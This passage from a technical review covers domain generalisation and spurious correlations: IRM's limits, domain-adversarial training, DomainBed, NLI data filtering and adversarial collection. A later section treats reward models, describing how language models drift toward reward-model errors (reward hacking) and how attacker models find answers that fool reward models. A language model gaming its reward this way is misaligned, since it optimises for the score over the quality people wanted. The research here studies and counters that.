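The penalised model is too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel in both training domains, so the penalty is zero, and the model has a lower training loss than the shape-only model. All three models still choose the class the shape indicates, so they are equally accurate, but the penalised model's confidence is the least reliable in the new domain. This false solution disappears if 25% of the labels are wrong, as in the original Colored MNIST, which may partly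 explain why the method worked there.

*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that IRM did no better than ERM on another coloured version of the digits, although a greyscale model worked perfectly. Each label had two colours, mixed 60:40 in one training domain and 40:60 in the other. If the two labels shared no colours, colour identified the label in both domains, so comparing the domains could not have shown that colour was spurious.

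### How many training domains are needed

Even the exact form of IRM can fail if there are too few domains. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which, for a given label, the core features have the same distribution in every domain, while the means of the dₑ spurious features vary between domains. They assumed unlimited data and an input that is a linear mixture of all the features.

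Under mild conditions, IRM's best solution uses only the core features if the number of training domains E exceeds dₑ. If E ≤ dₑ, its best solution relies on spurious features and has a lower training loss than the best classifier that uses only core features.

With too few training domains, a combination of spurious features can look stable. Suppose two spurious features each have a variance of 1. For the positive label, their averages are 2 and 1 in the first domain and 1 and 2 in the second, and for the negative label the signs are reversed. Each feature's predictive value changes between the domains, but their sum looks stable because it averages 3 for the positive label in both. In a new domain where the positive-label averages are −2 and −1, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training domain with averages of 1 and 1 would expose the problem, because no weighted sum of the two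 features would be equally predictive in all three domains.

Colored MNIST meets the requirement because it has two training domains and one spurious feature. Photographs can differ in many ways, including background, lighting and resolution, but benchmarks often have only three or four training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved that enough varied domains suffice in a linear setting, but had no result for fewer.

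For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a model can look almost perfectly invariant in training and still behave like ERM elsewhere. They constructed a model that ignores the spurious features on inputs close to the training domains and uses them on all others. In high dimensions, almost all training examples are close enough for the model to ignore those features, so IRM's penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different domain, the model uses the spurious features on most examples, and it does worse than chance if the spurious correlation reverses. The proof shows that such models exist and score well on IRM's objective, but it doesn't show that training a neural network would produce one.

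### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin and colleagues introduced domain-adversarial training, which trains a feature extractor together with a label classifier and a discriminator that predicts the domain from the features. Training updates the classifier and the discriminator to reduce their own losses. It updates the feature extractor using the classifier's gradient plus the discriminator's gradient multiplied by −λ, and this second term pushes the features toward making the domain harder to predict.

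Training against a domain discriminator can leave a spurious feature untouched, as Colored MNIST shows. About half the digits are red in both training domains, so the discriminator can't identify the domain from colour alone. It can only use the combination of colour and shape, which indicate the same label for 65% of digits in the first domain and 70% in the second. The network can remove this difference by discarding either feature, and keeping colour gives a lower label loss.

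A label-conditional version compares the domains separately for each label. Colour then helps distinguish the domains, because it matches the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues noted that this approach could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, but would fail if the mix of digits also changed between domains.

Domain-adversarial training can also lead to the opposite error, discarding a core feature. If patients at one hospital have more advanced disease, the signs of disease in their X-rays help to identify the hospital. The training then penalises the network for representing features needed for diagnosis.

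### The Ben-David bound

A bound proved by Ben-David and colleagues in 2010 helps to explain both the appeal of aligned features and their limits. Let ε_S(h) be classifier h's error rate in the source domain and ε_T(h) its error rate in the target domain. For every h in a set H of possible classifiers:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ\*

½·d(S, T) is the largest difference between the two domains in how often any two classifiers in H disagree. λ\* is the joint error, the lowest value of ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′) that any single classifier h′ in H can achieve. (It is unrelated to the penalty weight λ.)

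To derive the bound, let h\* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. If h is wrong on a target example, either h\* is also wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h\*) plus their rate of disagreement in the target domain. That rate is at most ½·d(S, T) higher than their rate of disagreement in the source domain. The source rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*). Adding these terms gives the bound.

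Domain-adversarial training lowers the source error and tries to reduce the difference between domains, but it does nothing to control the joint error. On Colored MNIST, with the pooled training domains as the source and the test domain as the target, the terms are:

| Feature kept | Source error | ½·d(S, T) | Joint error | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.15 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
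| Shape | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Both features are perfectly aligned and colour has the lower source error, so the sum of the two terms that training can reduce is lower for colour. The problem appears only in the joint error, because no rule based on colour works in both domains. Measuring the joint error requires labels from the target domain. If the target is unseen, even ½·d(S, T) is unknown, because the discriminator compares only the training domains with one another.

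### Limits on what can be learned

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, studied two obstacles, training domains that are too similar and problems that take too much computation. In their linear model, k of the d feature dimensions are core, and γ measures how much the spurious features differ between the E training domains. Under certain regularity conditions, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to:

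k(d − k) / (E·γ²)

Halving the difference between domains quadruples the number of examples needed. If the domains do not differ, no amount of data is enough. The differences must also cover every spurious direction. Zhou and colleagues guarantee this with a condition that requires at least one more domain than there are spurious dimensions, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found.

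The second obstacle can remain even when the data contain enough information. In synthetic experiments by Zhou and colleagues, checking every possible set of core features needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. With 20 features, 4 of them core, there are only 4,845 sets to check, but the number becomes unmanageable as features are added. Assuming, without proof, that a related search problem is hard, they showed that exhaustive search can solve some problems with a reasonable amount of data when no fast algorithm can. This result concerns specially constructed worst cases, so it does not show that typical image datasets are this difficult.

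They also trained networks on small samples of Colored MNIST:

| Accuracy in the new domain | 500 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Colour-adversarial training | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| Greyscale oracle | 82.0% | 93.0% |

The oracle scores above 75%, so this task must be easier than the 2019 version, and the two sets of results are not comparable. With 500 examples, IRM closed 3 points of the 13-point gap between ERM and the oracle, and results varied by more than 2 points between runs. Colour-adversarial training did better, but it explicitly suppresses colour, which requires knowing in advance that colour is the problem.

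Another of their results suggests that IRM's gains do not come entirely from comparing domains. With 2,000 examples and identical training domains, IRM had a worst-group accuracy of 61%, compared with 54% for ERM. According to the theory, IRM cannot learn which feature is stable from identical domains, so the penalty must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the network less confident. When the domains differed strongly, IRM's lead was about the same size, at 84% to 76%.

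The experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA are weaker evidence that diversity helps, because the "high diversity" versions also had a much weaker spurious correlation, which makes the task easier for any method. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 68% to 84%, while IRM's rose less, from 74% to 86%.

### DomainBed and model selection

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare such methods under the same conditions. Its first version, from 2020, covered nine methods, including ERM, IRM and domain-adversarial training, on seven image datasets. The researchers held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

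Carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the best published results. Its average accuracy was 85.7% on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method, and 67.5% on OfficeHome, up from 65.5%. Part of the improvement probably came from using a ResNet-50, since most earlier work on PACS used the smaller ResNet-18. But the other methods in DomainBed used the same network, and none of them beat ERM's average by more than one point.

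DomainBed includes three ways of choosing between trained models:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** hides each training domain in turn and picks the settings that work best on the hidden ones.
- **Test-domain validation** uses labelled examples from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods.

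The choice of validation data can matter more than the training method. According to *SAND-mask* (2021), ERM's average accuracy on DomainBed is 66.6% with training-domain validation and 68.7% with test-domain validation. On wildlife camera photographs, its accuracy rises from 46.1% to 53.0%. A researcher could therefore report a two-point gain for a new method that is no better than ERM if they tuned the new method on the test domain and ERM on the training domains.

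Colored MNIST is an extreme case. In the 2019 experiment, IRM was 17 points less accurate than ERM in the training domains, so training-domain validation would choose ERM, which fails in the test domain. Holding out one of the training domains for validation would not help either, because colour predicts the label better than digit shape does in both.

### When ERM is enough

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for ERM's strong results. In most image benchmarks, one classifier can be optimal in every domain. A dog has the same label in a photograph or a sketch, so knowing the domain would not improve a flexible enough model trained on pooled data.

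Sometimes, however, the correct label for the same input depends on the domain, as when people disagree about whether a sentence is positive. Suppose the best classifiers for two randomly chosen domains disagree on at least 20% of inputs, and each gives its preferred answer a probability at least 0.5 higher than any other answer. By Zhu and colleagues' theorem, even the best single classifier then has an error rate at least 5 percentage points higher than one that also receives information about the domain.

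Like ERM, IRM looks for one classifier for all domains, so it does not help when each domain is a different annotator. On sentences rated by many annotators, ERM's accuracy was 49.1% and IRM's was 48.1%. Adding the annotator's demographic profile to the input raised ERM's accuracy to 90.5%. For product reviews by people who did not appear in the training data, adding other reviews by the same person raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

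### Uneven gains in MMDG-Bench

In the most recent large comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) found larger gains on some tasks. They introduced MMDG-Bench, a benchmark for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to compare nine methods, including ERM, on 95 cross-domain tasks. Every method had the same data splits, network designs and tuning budget, and they chose models by training-domain validation.

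The table shows results for models trained on several domains and tested on a new one. The domain-adversarial method, JAT, applies gradient reversal to the features of each kind of input and to the combined features. The last column gives results for a model trained on data from the target domain.

| Task (what changes between domains) | ERM | Domain-adversarial | Best method | Trained on target |
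|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor faults (speed of rotation) | 69.90% | 70.88% | 78.23% | 99.87% |
| Kitchen actions (kitchen) | 59.78% | 62.98% | 64.87% | 71.05% |
| Actions by people, animals or cartoons (type of actor) | 68.93% | 69.75% | 70.95% | 92.81% |
| Sentiment (dataset, including language) | 65.63% | 66.14% | 66.60% | 75.22% |

(The two action tasks use video and sound.)

The gains over ERM varied by task. On motor faults, the best method gained more than eight points, and on kitchen actions it closed almost half the gap to a model trained on the target domain. Dong and colleagues describe the gains as marginal, which is fair only for sentiment, where the best method led by less than one point, and for actions by different types of actor, where the two-point lead was similar to the variation between runs.

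Domain-adversarial training beat ERM on all four averages, usually by a point or less. MOOSA did best on motor faults. It adds training tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another and solving jigsaw puzzles made from several kinds of input, but does not directly align the domains.

The "best method" column also depends on hindsight, since nobody can know in advance which method will do best in an unseen domain. MBCD, the best method on kitchen actions, scored 69.14% on motor faults, the lowest of all nine methods. MOOSA would have been a safer choice on the four tasks in the table, where it always beat ERM, but its average was about one point below ERM's on both action tasks when Dong and colleagues repeated them with transformer networks.

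The variety of the training domains also mattered. Every method did substantially worse when the networks learned to detect motor faults from data at a single speed. In one of the hardest cases, accuracy at the new speed ranged from 1.75% to 18.14% across methods.

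## Filtering, rewriting and adversarially collecting text data

Methods that compare domains need data from several of them, and many text datasets come from only one. Researchers can instead change the dataset by removing some examples, rewriting others or paying people to write harder ones. Much of this work concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither.

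The bias in the SNLI dataset comes from how crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses. They read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. An easy way to contradict a caption is to add a word like "nobody", so negation became a cue for contradiction. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues showed that a classifier that never saw the captions could label about 67% of the hypotheses correctly, twice what chance would give.

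Models also learn that a hypothesis built from the premise's own words usually follows from it. McCoy and colleagues built the HANS test in 2019 to expose this habit. It covers three patterns:

- **Lexical overlap:** the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order. "The baker thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the baker".
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The baker near the judge slept" does not imply "The judge slept".
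- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the baker slept, the judge left" does not imply "The baker slept".

In half of the HANS pairs the hypothesis does follow, so a model that relies entirely on overlap scores 50%.

### Down-weighting examples that a biased model solves

One remedy is to train a deliberately biased model and give less weight to the examples it gets right. The product-of-experts version works like this:

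1. Train a bias-only model b on a restricted input, such as the hypothesis alone or a few measures of word overlap, and freeze it.
2. Multiply its probability for each label by that of the main model p, which sees everything, and rescale:

   p̂(y|x) = p(y|x) · b(y|x) / Σₖ p(k|x) · b(k|x)

3. Minimise −log p̂ for the correct label, updating only p.
4. Discard b and use p alone on new data.

The gradient on the main model's score for the correct label has size 1 − p̂. If the main model gives each of three labels a probability of ⅓, ordinary training produces a gradient of 0.67. With the bias-only model included, the gradient falls to 0.05 when that model gives the correct label 95%, and rises to 0.95 when it gives the correct label 5%. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the cue misleads.

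The product is the right way to combine the two models if the labels are equally common and the cue is independent of the rest of the input given the label. Real sentences rarely meet the second condition. A variant, LMH (Clark and colleagues, 2019), raises b to a power that the main model learns for each example, with a penalty that discourages powers near zero, where b has little effect. Both methods require knowing the cue well enough to build a model that uses only that cue.

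### Filtering out easy examples

AFLite, introduced by Le Bras and colleagues in 2020, needs no description of the cue. It assumes that an example is suspect if simple classifiers find it easy:

1. Convert every example into a list of features with a language model fine-tuned on a small part of the data, and set that part aside.
2. Train many linear classifiers on random subsets of the rest and test each one on the examples it did not see.
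3. Score each example by how often the classifiers label it correctly.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, and repeat until the dataset is small enough.

*Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compared filtering with debiasing and two ways of adding data, on inference, question answering and handwritten digits. Filtering kept 10% of the training set. The table averages their results. "Other inference tests" covers seven scores from two collections of difficult sentence pairs, and the last two columns cover datasets from outside the training source.

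| Method | SNLI | HANS | Other inference tests | Question answering, six datasets | Digits, three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.6% | 46.1% | 68.4% | 32.9% | 46.0% |
| Extra datasets | 87.8% | 50.8% | 68.7% | 42.7% | 47.4% |
| Augmentation | 87.2% | 50.7% | 68.5% | 32.3% | 53.1% |
| Debiasing | 81.8% | 51.2% | 68.6% | 34.3% | 68.7% |
| Filtering | 62.6% | 59.6% | 68.4% | 21.4% | 33.6% |

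On inference, filtering had the highest average across the ten out-of-domain scores, but its whole advantage came from HANS. Accuracy rose from 21.7% to 38.5% on the constituent pattern and from 28.2% to 46.3% on the subsequence pattern. (Scores this far below 50% presumably cover only the pairs where the hypothesis does not follow.) On the other tests, no method improved on ordinary training by more than 0.3 points. Debiasing with LMH had similar results, with a smaller gain on HANS. Both methods reduced reliance on word overlap but did not make the model better at inference in general.

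Filtering lowered accuracy on every new dataset in question answering and digit classification. Part of the loss must come from discarding 90% of the data. But on digits, Gokhale and colleagues also trained networks on random samples of the same size, and these did better in new domains than networks trained on filtered data, so the choice of examples was itself harmful. In a toy problem with points on concentric circles, filtering removed the two biased clusters but also emptied whole sectors of the circles, so the classifier had no training data there.

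Extra datasets helped question answering most, with a gain of almost ten points. The five added collections of questions covered a wider range of styles and sources. The high score on digits for "debiasing" reflects augmentation, because the method passes each image through random filters that change its colours and textures.

Gokhale and colleagues also concluded that adding data improves resistance to attack and filtering harms it. On text, added data helped by about one point or less when questions and sentences were altered, and the extra digit dataset didn't help at all. Models trained on filtered text did worse under attack mostly because they were less accurate before any attack. Altering the questions lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 4.2 points (from 63.8% to 59.5%) and the filtered model's by 2.2 points (from 49.6% to 47.4%).

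### Editing an example until its label changes

Counterfactual editing keeps the biased examples in the training set and adds an edited copy of each, with a new label, to counter the bias. For example, a person changes as few words as possible to turn a film review labelled "positive" into a negative one.

Suppose most of the positive reviews mention romance, so "romantic" has become a cue for the positive label. An editor who changes "a moving romantic drama" to "a tedious romantic drama" reverses the label but keeps the cue. If every review is paired with an edited version like this, each unchanged word appears equally often under both labels and no longer predicts either. Nobody has to list the cues in advance, because the editors only need to know what makes a review negative. Generating images with new backgrounds instead changes the spurious feature and keeps the label.

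If editors usually reverse a review's sentiment by inserting "not" or swapping one adjective, those changed words become a new shortcut for the model. Kaushik and colleagues collected such edits for sentiment and natural language inference in 2020, and reported that models trained on them generalise better to other domains. The edits cost more than ordinary labels because someone has to rewrite a text rather than choose a category.

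### Writing examples that fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people write examples while a model answers them live. Adversarial NLI (Nie and colleagues, 2020) did this for inference in three rounds:

1. A worker receives a premise and a label, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label but that the current model gets wrong.
2. Other people check that the label is correct.
3. The researchers train a stronger model on the new examples together with older data.
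4. The next round of workers tries to fool the stronger model.

Each round improved accuracy on adversarial examples, and training on a mixture of adversarial and original data also improved accuracy on the original test sets. Neither result shows whether the models would do better on text not written to fool a model. A comparison with older datasets can't show this either, because they also differ in their workers, instructions and source texts.

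*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) removed those differences with a randomised experiment. Crowdworkers were randomly assigned to write questions that would fool the language model BERT, to write questions that would fool another language model, ELECTRA, or simply to write questions. Everyone worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and received a base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Workers in the adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that the model got wrong. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

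The researchers built three training sets of the same size, covering the same passages. If k of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, the first set got those k questions, the second got k random questions from the same adversarial group, and the third got k ordinary questions. The table shows results for RoBERTa, which no worker had tried to fool. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the reference answer exactly. The three adversarial tests come from earlier work by other researchers, and the twelve varied datasets come from the shared MRQA benchmark.

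| Training questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve varied datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3% | 43.9% |
| Adversarial, random | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, fooled BERT | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Existing data only | 26.7% | 46.6% |
| Existing data + ordinary | 28.7% | 47.7% |
| Existing data + adversarial, random | 37.0% | 47.0% |
| Existing data + adversarial, fooled BERT | 36.9% | 42.2% |

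Adversarial questions raised accuracy on other adversarial questions by eight or nine points, even when the tests targeted a different model. On the varied datasets they were worse than ordinary questions. Adding 11,330 questions that had fooled BERT to the existing 23,100 lowered RoBERTa's average by more than four points. BERT itself was a much weaker model, and the same addition raised its average from 20.2% to 29.3%, but ordinary questions raised it to 35.4%. (One of the twelve datasets, Natural Questions, supplied the passages, so only eleven are new sources.)

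The largest exception is DROP, which requires arithmetic over a passage. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on it after training on random adversarial questions and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones. This exception supports the general pattern because DROP was also collected adversarially.

Kaushik and colleagues compared ordinary questions with those that fooled BERT. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the adversarial ones. In samples of 100, 18 of the randomly chosen adversarial questions needed numerical reasoning, as did 7 of the ordinary ones. Workers had apparently noticed that BERT was good at dates and poor at numbers, and the bonus rewarded them for exploiting this. Adversarial collection thus replaced one collection bias with another, because the mix of questions reflects the weaknesses of one model.

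In most comparisons, questions that fooled BERT made worse training data than random questions from the same workers. They are a narrower selection, and they may also contain more errors, because a question with a wrong reference answer counts as having fooled the model and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. Kaushik and colleagues suggested giving workers existing questions to edit, which would keep the range of topics closer to the original.

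### Spurious cues in reward models

The same problem affects reward models, which score the answers of a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to a prompt x, and people choose the better one. Training then adjusts the score r to make the preferred answer y⁺ score higher than the rejected answer y⁻, by minimising:

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in scores into a probability. The reward model can lower this loss by using any feature that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. In the 700,000 training pairs used in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time. Like length, bold type, a confident tone and agreement with the user can be cues.

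A classifier with such a bias makes mistakes on unusual inputs. A reward model's bias does more damage, because training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest. The language model's answers drift away from those that people compared to train the reward model, so the reward model always ends up scoring answers from a domain that its own errors helped to create. Researchers call the result reward hacking.

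Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not stop a model from relying on a spurious feature. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) attributes this reliance to either of two causes, both of which persist with unlimited data. Preferred answers may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may correlate with a core feature and share its predictive power.

### Training for consistency under paraphrase

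Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, measured how easily reward models' judgments change. They took RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, and altered it in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some alterations are harmless, such as paraphrases, typing errors or extra spaces around punctuation. Others are meant to mislead the model, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program.

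All ten leading models tested lost accuracy, in some cases to below the 50% expected by chance. One alteration exposed a bias in RewardBench itself. In every mathematics pair, the correct solution puts its answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The best of the seven models that output a score lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations, so the original ranking also doesn't reliably predict which model will do best on altered inputs.

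To make a model more stable, Wu and colleagues paraphrased each training answer y into ỹ with another language model and penalised any difference in score. If s is the score that people gave, the loss is:

( r(x, y) − s )² + α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

They set α to 10. These are the accuracies, averaged over the alterations:

| RewardBench category | Original pairs, standard | Original pairs, with penalty | Altered pairs, standard | Altered pairs, with penalty |
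|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the loss of accuracy under alteration shrank in every category, for example from 16.6 to 8.7 points on Chat Hard. Part of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On Safety, all of it does, and the penalised model was less accurate on the altered pairs too. In the other categories, accuracy on the altered pairs rose by three to four points, and the gains extend to alterations that the model never trained on. On Chat, the loss under alterations other than paraphrase fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points.

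The training data consisted of open-ended conversations, so the gain on mathematics and code is also a gain in a new domain. When each reward model was used to pick the best of 64 answers, the penalised model's picks won up to 59% of comparisons with the standard model's. The language model that judged these comparisons had also written the paraphrases, which could have favoured the penalised model.

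### Pairs that break the link between cue and label

Liu and colleagues removed cues by borrowing answers from other prompts. For each prompt, they added pairs of two kinds:

- **One answer on topic:** the on-topic answer wins, whether people had preferred or rejected it in its original pair.
- **Neither answer on topic:** the pair is a tie.

In the added pairs, the winner and the loser can each be a response that won or lost its original comparison, so a cue such as bold type is about equally common in both. The model has to use the prompt to tell them apart. The method creates 14 new pairs for every original one. Liu and colleagues kept those that an ordinary reward model judged badly, which brought the training set to 2.4 million pairs.

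On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain was largest on Chat Hard (51.5% to 65.6%), while accuracy on Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggested that mathematics and code are less affected by such cues. Off-topic answers may also train the model to reward relevance, which is a weak indicator of whether a proof is correct.

A language model trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Its win rate in comparisons with GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5% when adjusted for length, but only from 41.1% to 43.3% without the adjustment, so most of the measured improvement came from less padding. An existing method that separates only length from quality did almost as well, with an adjusted win rate of 48.3%.

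Liu and colleagues also planted a cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers. Their model selected answers with this phrase less often than the ordinary model did. This is good evidence that the added pairs reduce reliance on cues that do not depend on the prompt, but flattery does depend on it. An answer borrowed from another prompt will not happen to agree with what this user believes, so the added pairs do not stop agreement from predicting which answer is preferred.

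Tie training uses more precise pairs. Both answers have the same quality and differ only in the spurious features, and each is equally often the "winner". Moya and colleagues studied which ties are worth including when training a language model directly on preferences. If the model's scores for the two answers differ by m, and d is the difference in their spurious features, the tie changes the weights on those features in proportion to:

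tanh(m/2) · d

Training on a tie has no effect if the model already scores both options equally. Moya and colleagues therefore chose the ties with the largest score differences, and tested the models on data where the spurious correlations were reversed. In one task, the model recommended hotels, and seven irrelevant details of each hotel, such as the building's age, correlated with its quality in the training data. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In the other task, the safer answer usually contained more emojis, and accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

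The effects are large under the hardest kind of correlation shift, but the researchers had created the cues themselves and knew exactly how to alter them. Moya and colleagues describe finding reliable ties for natural preference data as an open problem. The model also had only one billion parameters.

Rewriting can measure reliance on cues as well as reduce it. *DynaCF* (2026) takes each preferred answer and generates versions with the same content but plainer formatting, less padding or a neutral tone. It then records how much the reward model's margin over the rejected answer changes, and whether the preference flips. This measures reliance only on the cues that the rewriting neutralises.

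### Searching for answers that fool the reward model

Instead of listing cues, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find them. The attacker earns a high reward for answers that the target model r₁ likes and a second reward model r₂ dislikes:

reward = r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y), if r₁(x, y) exceeds the average score of ordinary answers

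If r₁ does not exceed that average, the attacker receives a much lower reward. The researchers then paired about 1,000 of the resulting answers with ordinary answers that were better, added the pairs to the training data and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Human judges agreed that between 79% and 100% of the attacks on three leading reward models had succeeded. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on the others.

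The retrained reward model let a language model keep improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. The language model's peak quality was only slightly higher, and the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs worsened the results, probably because the attacks resemble one another. The whole procedure used 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

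This search is poorly suited to finding dataset bias. It looks for answers on which two reward models disagree, but two models trained on the same comparisons will both learn any preference for length or flattery in those comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search misses errors common to both models. It does find the peculiarities of a single model, and removing those made training more stable.

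### Removing one cue can strengthen another

Several methods from 2026 change the reward model's internal features. *HARVE* (2026) pairs good answers with answers that exploit a known weakness, and finds the directions in the model's features that separate the two. It then subtracts those directions from the final layer's weights, without retraining. Its test set has 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of exploit, and all eight reward models tested failed severely on some kinds. The edit improved robustness across the eight models while preserving general accuracy, but it needs examples of selected exploits.

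Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a second network to reconstruct the prompt's intent from the answer. They use its errors to steer the reward model towards content that depends on the prompt, and so avoid naming the cues. The second network picked shorter and less flattering answers 87.7% of the time.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates features that should affect the reward from those that should not. On mathematics problems, its reward model's scores barely changed with answer length. The ordinary reward models in the same test scored longer solutions markedly lower, although they usually favor longer answers in conversation. A fixed length penalty could therefore correct the bias in conversation but worsen it in mathematics.

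Even within one domain, correcting one bias can cause another problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter language model with a reward that subtracted points for each token, a word or piece of a word. With the strongest penalty, answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy.

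A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a language model's answers vary in length and in confidence, each with a variance of 1. Their correlation is −0.5, because hedging takes words. The reward gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5. If the features are Gaussian and training includes the usual penalty for departing from the original model, the average of each feature shifts in proportion to the covariance matrix times the weights:

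| Reward weights (length, confidence) | Correlation | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | −0.5 | +0.75 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | +0.50 |

When answer length and confidence are negatively correlated, a preference for long answers also lowers the model's confidence. Removing that preference makes the model overconfident, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed. If length and confidence are uncorrelated, the same correction works without this side effect.

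Whether a correction succeeds, moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far depends on the language model, so it cannot be predicted from the reward weights. Lamparth and colleagues proved more generally that no test that scores a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from the other two outcomes, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. Distinguishing them requires comparing the answers produced under the old and new rewards, and measuring several cues besides the one the correction targets.

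They also re-examined a published method that adjusts rewards for length. With all prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer answers.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published reward corrections. Five lowered the quality of answers in at least one setting. Twelve improved the answers of a language model that had used the corrected reward, but their papers reported too little about other cues to show that the bias had gone. The other thirteen were not tested for their effect on the model's answers.

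## Larger and more varied pretraining data

The methods so far try to correct the faults of a narrow dataset. Another approach is to train on data so varied that few of the accidental patterns created by how it was collected hold across all of it. In Taori and colleagues' study of 204 ImageNet models, almost nothing raised effective robustness. The main exception was training on more varied data, but the gains were small. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP achieved much larger gains.

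### Learning from captions

CLIP learns from images and the text that accompanied them on the web, 400 million pairs in the original version. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. In a batch of n pairs, let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between image i and caption j. The loss for image i is:

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

Here τ is a learned constant that controls how sharply the loss separates similar captions. The loss is low when an image is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A second term compares each caption with the images in the same way, and the two terms together are called a contrastive loss.

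To classify a new image, a user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a payphone" for each category and picks the sentence most similar to the image. This method, called zero-shot classification, is a form of direct transfer because it needs no training on the new task.

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). CLIP also has high effective robustness on sketches, artistic renditions and the unusual scenes of ObjectNet. Part of this advantage may come from the baseline. The standard ImageNet test set has the same source as an ImageNet model's training data, but neither test set shares a source with CLIP's training data, so we should expect CLIP's accuracy to drop less between them.

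### Five possible causes

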